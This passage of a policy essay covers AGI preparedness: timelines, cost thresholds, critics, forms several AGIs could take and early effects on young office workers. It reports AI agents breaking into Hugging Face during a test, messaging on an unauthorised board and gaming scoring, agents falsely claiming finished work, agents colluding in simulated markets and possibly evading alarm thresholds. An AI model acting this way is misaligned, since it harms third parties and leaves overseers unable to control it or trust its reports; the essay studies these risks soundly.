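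Some forecasters expect major progress much sooner. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI currently makes the engineers twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone comes when they work at 20 times their unaided speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times that speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If AI currently makes the engineers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the gain needs nearly nine doublings, and the date moves to the spring of 2030. Both dates assume that nobody slows development, and both are for an AI that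 can replace programmers, which is not yet an AGI.

A government that aims to be ready by the experts' median date for AGI accepts a 50% chance of being late, because AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. If it is five years late, people go without the protection altogether, whereas being five years early only means paying for five years of upkeep. Unless the upkeep is very expensive, the government should choose an earlier date. Using the date by which the experts see a 1 in 4 chance of AGI makes the latest start date 11 years earlier, and still leaves a 1 in 4 chance of being late, which is quite high.

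Median estimates also change. In October 2025, the Metaculus estimate on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, and by October 2026 it was back to September 2027. In July, the estimate for the first general AI was October 2032, which put the latest start at July 2027. Three months later, the estimate was November 2030, which put the latest start at August 2025. A ministry that decided in July to wait until the next year would have learned in October that it was already 14 months late. This step has gone wrong if officials keep revising the starting date and never start.

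One big law that 27 countries had to negotiate had a lead time of five years and three months. Other measures are much faster. Britain announced its pandemic furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and took the first claims a month later. It could do this because employers were already sending payroll data to the tax office every time they paid staff. Planners therefore need to estimate a separate lead time for each measure, and shortening the long ones is some of the most useful work they can do now.

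### When a programme pays for itself

Instead of choosing a date, a finance ministry can ask how likely AGI has to be in a given year for a programme to be worth its cost. Suppose that:

- the programme costs $2 billion a year;
- an unprepared country would lose $1 trillion when AGI arrives;
- the programme would cut that loss by 2%, or $20 billion.

The programme breaks even when the yearly chance of arrival, multiplied by $20 billion, equals $2 billion. So it pays if the chance is above 10% a year. If it would cut the loss by 10% instead, it would save $100 billion, and the threshold falls to 2%. In general,

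threshold = yearly cost ÷ (share of the loss avoided × size of the loss).

These figures are invented to illustrate the method. Real AGI would probably not arrive on a single day or produce a single bill, especially if there were several systems with different owners.

Whether the programme is worth its cost depends heavily on which forecast is used. The Metaculus dates for general AI imply a chance of arrival of about 14% a year between March 2028 and November 2030, if it hasn't arrived before then. At that rate, both versions of the programme are worth their cost. The expert survey implies an average of a little under 2% a year until 2039, which leaves the weaker version far short of justifying its cost and the stronger one just short. Between 2039 and 2050 the experts' yearly chance rises to about 2.6%, enough to justify the stronger version. Money spent this year may buy protection only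 several years from now, so the relevant figure is the chance of arrival once the measure is ready.

In the formula, doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the share avoided or halving the cost, but the inputs aren't equally uncertain. A ministry can get a reasonable estimate of the cost from its own accounts, while its estimate of the loss might be wrong by a factor of ten. The share of the loss that the programme would avoid is the most troublesome input, because it could easily be zero. It could even be negative if a bad plan locked officials into the wrong response, and then no probability of AGI would justify paying for the programme.

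This is also where advocates of planning can most easily fool themselves, because anyone can make a programme look worthwhile by assuming a bigger catastrophe. Assuming a loss of $100 trillion lowers the first threshold from 10% to 0.1%. A finance ministry should ask which loss the programme would prevent, how it would do so, and what has happened when governments tried something similar.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparing for AGI to buying home insurance, which nobody can do once a fire has started. The comparison is good on timing, but a ministry preparing for AGI has no equivalent of insurers' records of thousands of fires, or of a policy that specifies what it will pay.

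### The Year 2000 problem

Even afterwards, it may be hard to tell how much loss the preparations prevented. In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting the dates. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the work. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the work had been a waste of money.

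The morning would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or the alarm had been false. A few failures showed what the fault could do. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But these failures don't show that all of the $100 billion was well spent. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and small organisations that had done little got through the date change about as well as those that had done a lot, so it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix things as they broke.

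Quiggin's comparison is the right kind of evidence, but it probably understates the value of the repairs, because countries that started late often had fewer old computers and could use corrected software that others had already paid for. The core repairs were probably worth it, though some of the other work probably wasn't. AGI planners could make their own measures easier to judge by writing down beforehand what they expect to happen without each one, and perhaps by introducing some of them in only half the regions at first.

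The Year 2000 problem was also much easier to plan for. Everyone knew the date, and a programmer could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke.

### The case against planning now

David Collingridge described the general difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't see what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, jobs and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

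The EU's AI Act had the problems of both early and late planning. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations. The final rules came into force well after hundreds of millions of people had started using the models. But a government that had waited for ChatGPT before proposing anything would probably have finished even later.

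Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct later, rather than waiting. This favours some preparations over others. Hiring people who can test models, or replacing an old benefits system, requires much less guessing about what AI agents will be like than writing a detailed licensing law for them. Governments can also agree on rules that take effect only under stated conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that limits on claiming resources in space could begin only when an intelligence explosion does, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. This reduces the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to choose the condition.

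Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject the premise that AGI needs its own preparations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that inventing a technology is quick compared with putting it to use. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, and their regulators can slow them further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to spread over decades. They would use the time to make society more resilient in general, for example by improving cybersecurity, and they distrust drastic measures based on predictions of superintelligence.

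Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that much of the economy will adopt AI slowly. A hospital won't rebuild its wards because a model has done well on a test. But some of the dangers don't depend on adoption. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 hadn't been released to customers, and criminals won't wait for a regulator's approval before using AI. Better cybersecurity would help in both cases, so general resilience is a large part of the answer. But a few specific measures, such as negotiating agreements between governments and training safety inspectors, take too long to leave until after an accident. Preparation for these has to start before anyone knows whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

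Others object that talk of AGI distracts from the people AI is already harming. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers and the growing power of a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They found that reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms like bias and misinformation.

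That result concerns the public's worries, but officials have limited time, and a day spent on superintelligence can't be spent on biased hiring software. The conflict is smaller when the same measure helps with both. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a computer model's risk scores. A quick way to appeal to a person with the power to overturn a computer's decision would have helped those parents, and it would also help people wrongly judged by much more capable agents. The critics have a strong case against any AGI plan that would do nothing for people harmed by AI this year.

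The most radical critics want governments to prohibit AGI and fear that preparing for it concedes the argument. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sanders, a senator from Vermont, introduced the bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 3 September 2026. But Forkast, a news site, described it as forthcoming legislation that still had no bill number or committee. Forkast contrasted the bill with principles that all G20 members had endorsed one or two days earlier, which advise against creating new regulators just for AI.

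According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Despite its title, the Act would therefore cover AGI as well as superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a system for reviewing models. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison.

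Supporters of a ban reasonably worry that planning for AGI could make it more likely to arrive. In the early 1980s the historian E. P. Thompson argued that British civil defence made nuclear war more likely, because teaching families to shelter from an attack made such a war seem survivable. Planning for AGI could have the same effect if voters came to believe that the government had everything under control. It could also give people a financial interest in AGI, for instance if a state paid for pensions with taxes on AI companies.

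But a ban takes a lot of planning too. Someone has to set up the agency, find out which models are close to the ban's limit and negotiate with countries that haven't banned anything. Sanders and Casar would also have the agency supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, which would be necessary only if someone had built it despite the ban. Until a ban passes, the companies can continue development. The sensible response to Thompson's worry is to make stopping development one of the actions the plan prepares for, so that the plan doesn't assume AGI must arrive.

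### Measures the critics might accept

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress answered the following month with a report on what the government should do while it is still unsure whether pacing is wise. In a summary of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give five criteria. A measure should:

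1. restrict only those AI development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

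The third criterion is closest to the ordinary meaning of "low-regret", and the break-even formula can test it. One of the 23 recommendations is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year. Using the same invented $1 trillion loss and the experts' low chance of just under 2% a year, the centre would pay for itself if its work reduced the loss by about half of one per cent. It still isn't certain to achieve that, but the standard is far easier to meet than the $2 billion programme's.

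Some of the recommendations don't look low-regret to everyone. The Institute for Progress also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, to lengthen America's lead over China. Those controls reduce manufacturers' sales and slow the spread of AI in countries that can't buy the chips, which is in tension with the second criterion. A cautious country subject to the controls could also object that they fail the fourth. The controls might still be a good idea, but that depends on how likely the risks are and whether a longer American lead would make the world safer, and low-regret measures should avoid such disputes.

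Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of the rest. They already support whistleblower protections, AI accident reporting and better cyber defences, all of which are on the institute's list. Someone persuaded by Collingridge should like the criteria too, since most of the money would go on knowledge and staff that remain useful when the technology changes. The G20 governments could agree to work through existing agencies, though some might object to new reporting laws.

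Critics who care mainly about present harms would find the first criterion harder to accept, because it would rule out restrictions on developing software that makes unfair but reversible decisions about who gets a loan or a job. They could support accident reporting if it also covered that software, but they would have good reason to reject the five criteria as a complete policy for AI.

Supporters of a ban could not accept all the criteria, because Fist and colleagues want existing AI to spread faster, and the institute's version of pacing might allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. But the institute also recommends developing equipment to verify what a data centre is doing, so that countries that don't trust each other can check that both are keeping an agreement. An international ban on AGI would need that equipment at least as much as a slowdown would, and it would have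 to be developed before the treaty is signed.

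## What forms the arrival of several AGIs could take

If the first AGI turned out to be dangerous, the obvious thing for a government to do would be to ask the owner to switch it off. That would work only if the system had an owner, if the owner controlled every copy, and if nobody else had a system just as capable. Planners can't assume any of this, because several AGIs could arrive in at least four ways:

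- Rival companies and states build systems of similar ability.
- A company publishes its model, and anyone with suitable chips can run it.
- One company runs a very large number of copies of its own model.
- Specialised agents join up into a patchwork AGI, with a general ability that none of them has alone.

These forms can occur at the same time, and one can turn into another. One system could also pull so far ahead that the rest hardly matter.

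### Rival companies and states

Frontier developers tend to build systems with similar abilities at similar times because they buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same text. Once one company has shown that something works, the others know it is worth trying. Governments that don't want to depend on a foreign company also support domestic ones.

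Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

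Seventeen changes in the lead overstates the competition between companies, because one OpenAI model overtaking another counts as a change. Some of the differences in score are also tiny. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, and the margin of error for each runs from about 158 to about 170. A company could also be much further ahead with a model it hasn't released.

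The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

If these gaps persist, the world would have only one AGI for a few weeks or months, and China would probably have its own within about a year. That is too little time to negotiate a treaty with the first owner alone. But the gaps come from a period when people did most of the research, and they might not last once AI systems do it.

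### Openly released models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Other people can copy them, run the model on their own machines and train it further, including to remove its refusal to help with dangerous requests. The largest open models need a server that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most users rent time on somebody else's.

Companies have commercial reasons to release open models, such as attracting programmers or undercutting a rival that charges for access. Open models can also benefit the public. A hospital, for example, can run one without sending its patients' records to another company, and no foreign developer can cut off its access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries, so that a small group can't use it to take power.

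Since January 2026, the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of only four months, or 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points, so the gap has not changed much. It varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can work out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities if developers have trained the models on similar questions.

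(It may seem odd that open models trail by four months and Chinese models by seven, since many of the best open models are Chinese. The first average covers only 2026, and the second goes back to 2023.)

The lag gives planners some notice. If a closed model is found to help amateurs make a dangerous virus, a model that anyone can download may be able to do the same about four months later. A government could perhaps warn its laboratories and suppliers in that time, but a new screening system for synthetic DNA orders would take longer, so work on it would have to start before the closed model came out. The length of the lag also depends on the handful of companies that publish downloadable models. If they stopped releasing new ones, existing models would still circulate but would fall further behind the closed models.

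### Many copies of one model

One Anthropic platform has run about 30,000 agents at the same time. Most of them presumably worked independently, but copies of the same AI are more worrying when they start to cooperate.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

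The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI could switch the agents off, but it didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. 1,200 agents is only 4% of the number on Anthropic's platform.

About 500 of the agents didn't join in, so a planner can't predict what a large group will do by studying one member. But such groups have advantages over human teams. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that copies of one model are less likely to pursue conflicting goals. A coordinating agent could also deal directly with every member, whereas a person in charge of 1,200 staff needs several layers of managers.

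The number of copies could grow quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. They base the second figure mainly on prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

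Multiplying the two gives their figure of 25-fold growth a year. At that rate, 30,000 agents become 750,000 in a year, and the number doubles about every 11 weeks.

Each part of this is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a range of 2.3 to 2.7 for the 2.5 figure, "with wide uncertainty", which would mean between 690,000 and 810,000 agents. The efficiency figure matters much more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a gain of about 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also have slower scenarios for total AI research effort, and the growth rates in those scenarios can stand in for the growth in copies.

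| Assumption | Growth per year | Agents after one year | Agents after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 25-fold | 750,000 | 19 million |
| Growth slows as developers approach limits on power and chips | 12-fold | 360,000 | 4.3 million |
| Computing power grows 2.5-fold, efficiency 3.2-fold | 8-fold | 240,000 | 1.9 million |
| Training runs stop growing and other progress slows | 5-fold | 150,000 | 750,000 |
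| Only computing power grows | 2.5-fold | 75,000 | 190,000 |

Even the bottom row assumes that the company uses all its extra capacity to run more copies. It might prefer to run a smarter model or let each agent think for longer, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would often be more productive. A platform also can't have 750,000 agents at work unless customers have that many jobs they trust an agent with, and customers may move to a rival platform. Growth could also be faster if companies keep finding better ways to use models after the initial training. In that case, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the number of agents might grow 75-fold in a year, to 2.25 million.

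If an agent can't do a task at all, 750,000 copies of it may not be able to either. Tadepalli objects to standard models of research in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Patchwork AGI

Agents with different skills might do together what none could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AGI could first appear this way. Most safety methods examine one system at a time, so developers could test every member of such a group and find no AGI.

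Tomašev and colleagues start from the uneven abilities of AI models, which can solve hard scientific problems and then make silly mistakes on easy ones. A user can get round this by sending each part of a job to an agent that is good at it. Using specialised agents can also save money. A company with a million invoices to read doesn't need a model that can also prove theorems. If a specialised agent costs 1 cent per invoice and a frontier model costs 20 cents, the company can pay $10,000 instead of $200,000. The researchers expect that specialists could remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models became much less expensive.

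The agents then have to be able to work together. Linking each of 50 agents from different companies to every other agent would need 1,225 custom connections. With a shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging requests and results, each agent needs to adopt the rules only once. The Model Context Protocol already connects models to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents pass work to one another.

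Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a financial report:

1. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the agents in the example could have produced the report alone. But the report is only one kind of task, and a single frontier model with a browser and a way to run code can now attempt all four steps. To count as a patchwork AGI, the network would have to do what none of its agents could do alone in law, medicine, engineering and most other mental work, including jobs its designers never thought of.

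A network of agents might become a patchwork AGI gradually, as people added more agents, or suddenly, if someone introduced a better orchestrator, the agent that decides who does what. Tomašev and colleagues think it might also happen without an orchestrator, if agents could look up other agents' skills in a directory and buy them. They would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if some of its members were people, as long as the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

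The timing would depend on how much it costs to connect agents and reorganise work around them. If that remains expensive, the network of agents will stay sparse. If connecting agents becomes almost free, Tomašev and colleagues fear the network could grow faster than anyone can make it safe.

The weak point here is the assumption that specialist models will survive. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a model, BloombergGPT, on decades of its own financial documents. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was not specialised for finance, did better on most of the financial tests they compared. If general models keep overtaking specialist ones, the first AGI will probably be a single model. But specialist models can remain in use if they are cheaper, even when they are less capable. Even OpenAI, which made GPT-4, launched GPT-5 in 2025 with a router that sent easy questions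 to a faster model.

### How anyone would notice

A developer can give a single model a test and announce the score, but nobody owns a patchwork AGI or has a reason to test it. Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs to watch for:

- A group regularly completes tasks that none of its members can complete alone, across enough fields to count as general.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can do keep getting harder.
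- New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability at an increasing rate.
- Some agents settle into a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information, which the authors call an "intelligence core".
- The group's problem-solving improves suddenly while it is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

The first sign is the most useful because it is closest to the definition, and a testing agency could check it. Suppose a group of agents completes 80 out of 100 varied tasks. The agency then gives the same tasks to each member separately and finds that, for 60 of the 80, at least one member can complete the task alone. Only the group completed the other 20. The agency should also give a single agent as much computing power as the whole group used, since some of the 20 might just need more time. If the 20 tasks are all in finance, the group has added only a specialized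 ability, but planners should start to worry if the tasks come from twenty different professions, because the added ability is then broad.

The other signs require records of which agents communicate with which. A platform has these records for its own agents, but nobody has them for communication between platforms. Agents are also hard to track because their owners can delete, restart and copy them, and because agents can create helpers. Tomašev and colleagues expect that if agents learned what level of activity sets off an alarm, they would stay just below it, so the researchers want some of the measures kept secret.

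Even a simple count of agents can be misleading. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, but only about 90,700 were active over a three-week period. The paper is unreviewed, its figures are second-hand, and it comes from a foundation that is developing a blockchain for agents. A government that relied on registrations would have overestimated the active population more than eightfold.

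### When groups do worse

Putting agents together doesn't reliably make them more capable. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

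The financial result suggests that Tomašev and colleagues chose a favourable example. Several agents can read different filings at the same time, but they can't take the third step in a plan before the second is done. Messages between agents also take computing power that a single agent would use on the problem. Kim and colleagues found that teams helped little, or did harm, when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this remains true of newer models, teams will add less as individual models improve, which counts against patchwork AGI.

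Teams of agents are also expensive to run. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. But its figures imply that the team used nearly four times as many tokens, which may explain some of the improvement.

Experiments in 2026 have looked more at how groups of agents misbehave. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with a group of live agents, often trying to make them fail. Ruan describes the results as sixteen case studies in which the problems came from giving models memory, tools and authority, not from weaknesses in the models. Some agents reported that they had finished a job when they hadn't. In a chain like the one that produced the financial report, the next agent would have continued as if the job were done.

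Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutional AI* that agents which behave properly on their own may learn to collude when they deal with one another repeatedly. A companion paper tested this in simulated markets, where agents ran competing companies and decided how much to produce. With nothing to restrain them, the agents colluded severely in half of the runs, and a written instruction forbidding collusion made no reliable difference. Each agent was only pursuing profit as instructed, so testing the agents one at a time might not have revealed the problem.

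None of these groups came close to being an AGI, but they suggest that planners will have to deal with badly behaved groups of ordinary agents well before a patchwork AGI appears, if one ever does.

### One dominant system or many

Long before there were AI agents to experiment on, people disagreed about whether to expect one powerful AI or many. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can permanently prevent any threat to its position. A singleton could be a world government, a dictator or an AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that the outcome depends heavily on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will make the transition at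 around the same time. Bostrom expected the change to be explosive.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler thought that superhuman ability was more likely to come from many AI services than from a single agent with its own goals. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and then stop. He thought AI research could also be automated this way, so nobody would need to build such an agent. Patchwork AGI draws heavily on this idea, but Drexler's services carry out tasks that people have set, while Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that join up without anyone intending it.

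The AI industry of 2026 fits neither picture well. Companies sell thousands of services, as Drexler expected, but most of those services run on a few general models. No company has kept a long lead since GPT-4.

Still, there is a good argument that one system could pull ahead. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, a four-month lead over the nearest rival is worth roughly a threefold advantage in that effort, which is useful but hardly decisive. If the leader's AI systems then take over its research and its growth rate rises to 25-fold a month, the same four months would be worth an advantage of nearly 400,000-fold. Even without slowing down, the rival would have no realistic chance of competing in the meantime. The leader could also keep its best models to itself so that nobody could learn from them, and use them to stop others from catching up.

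This depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better AI systems quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse give it roughly even odds, and it happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He finds that it requires fast enough improvement in both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing power). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

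Tadepalli calculates how many times capability and efficiency each double when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both numbers are above 1. His estimate for capability is 3.45, well above that threshold, but his estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends mostly on the efficiency figure, which researchers have measured badly. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments, and a shortage for either purpose could slow progress further.

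Even if progress accelerates, one system won't necessarily dominate. Rivals can automate their own research a few months later, and they will catch up if the leader's progress levels off before the leader has done anything to stop them. They also own a large share of the world's chips. Employees change jobs and take their knowledge with them, spies steal model weights, and foreign governments are likely to intervene. The leader would have to overcome all of these obstacles fairly quickly, and preferably in secret.

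Several AGIs therefore look more likely than one dominant system, at least at first. But the chance that one system will dominate is far too high to ignore, and some measures against it, such as an agreement to share power, are possible only before that happens.

It is less clear whether one AGI or several would be safer. A singleton could settle conflicts that rivals can't, but nobody could remove a bad one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch the agents' messages, while a model's reasoning is hard to read. That is true only if the agents communicate where overseers are looking, and OpenAI's agents used a board that nobody had authorised.

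### What each form asks of a planner

A government should check that its plan would work for more than one of these forms, though it doesn't have to predict which will arrive. If every emergency measure begins with a phone call to a single company, the plan covers only the case where that company controls all the copies. It wouldn't work for an open model, which thousands of people may be running on their own servers. Copies of a closed model are technically much easier to switch off, but hospitals and tax offices may have come to depend on them, so the plan also needs a way to keep those services running without the model.

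| Form | Whom to negotiate with | What to switch off | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival systems | Every frontier developer and its government | Each developer's data centres, though the others keep running | Months between the leader and its rivals |
| Openly released models | The developer before release, and the companies that rent out servers afterwards | Copies on rented servers, but not private ones | Months of lag behind closed models, and copies on rented servers |
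| Many copies of one model | The developer | All the copies at once, along with the services that use them | Agents at work and the messages between them |
| Patchwork AGI | Platforms, the agents' owners and the organisations that maintain the protocols | Connections between agents | Tasks that the group can do and its members can't |
| One dominant system | The leading developer and its government, before the lead becomes permanent | The leader's data centres, while outsiders still can | The size of the lead and how fast it is growing |

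## Working out who would be affected

Suppose an insurance company hands its claims work to AI agents. Customers get their money sooner and the owners make a larger profit, but a 22-year-old who would have joined the claims department has to look for work elsewhere. She won't appear in any count of redundancies, because she never had the job. To find people like her, a planner has to trace each effect until it reaches a person, and do this separately for each way the AGIs might arrive.

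### Tracing an effect to a person

The planner takes one form, such as many copies of a single model, and follows its effects through five parts of life:

- work, including what people learn on the job;
- safety, including from crime and from computer failures;
- political influence;
- public services;
- personal life, such as health, family and where people live.

For each effect, the planner then asks who bears it, who chose it and who can object.

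The people affected by a single faulty agent can differ a lot in whether they chose it and what they can do if it harms them. The company that bought it chose it and can sue the seller. A patient whose hospital bought it had no say in the purchase but can complain to the hospital. A stranger whose website the agent breaks into also had no say, and may never find out. Planners should start with people in the stranger's position, because the others already have some ways to protect themselves.

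The form in which these systems arrive can change who is harmed and whether they have a company to complain to. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 10% of good loan applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 good applicant in 100,000 is turned down by all five. If the banks all use copies of the same model and give it the same information, as many as 1 in 10 could be. Someone harmed by an openly released model may have no company to complain to, and in a patchwork of agents from different companies, each company can blame another's agent.

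A list of affected groups is probably incomplete if everyone on it has a trade association. Job seekers, children and foreigners usually don't.

### Young people looking for office work

The best-known evidence on who loses work first comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses American records from the payroll company ADP, covering a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, divides them into five groups, and follows employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

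Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in exposed jobs, there were now 89, which is 19% below the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. The 19% is a shortfall against other young workers, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

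Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. Brynjolfsson's explanation, in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), is that language models learn from written material, which is also most of what a new graduate knows, but lack the knowledge that people pick up only by doing a job.

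Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of those employed, so a ministry that watched only the total would have missed the problem.

It isn't clear how much of the shortfall AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to know. Employment trends in more and less exposed jobs already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Exposed jobs also have a higher share of graduates. In a version of the data that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers allowed for the share of workers with degrees, the gap shrank to 9 points. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at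 university, allowing for education also removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Junior staff are harder to supervise and learn less when they or their managers are at home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI were largely the ones that people can do from home (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77). When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect mostly disappeared.

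But their data end in 2025 and cover only the balance between junior and senior hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to their own data, which run to June 2026, and the 18-point gap narrowed only to 15 points. Remote work probably explains part of the decline, but the two causes overlap too much to say with confidence how much each contributed.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those of earlier summers. Unemployment was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, compared with 6.3% to 7.8% in previous summers since 2022, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent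 grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. The graduates' rate hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't searching for one added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise.

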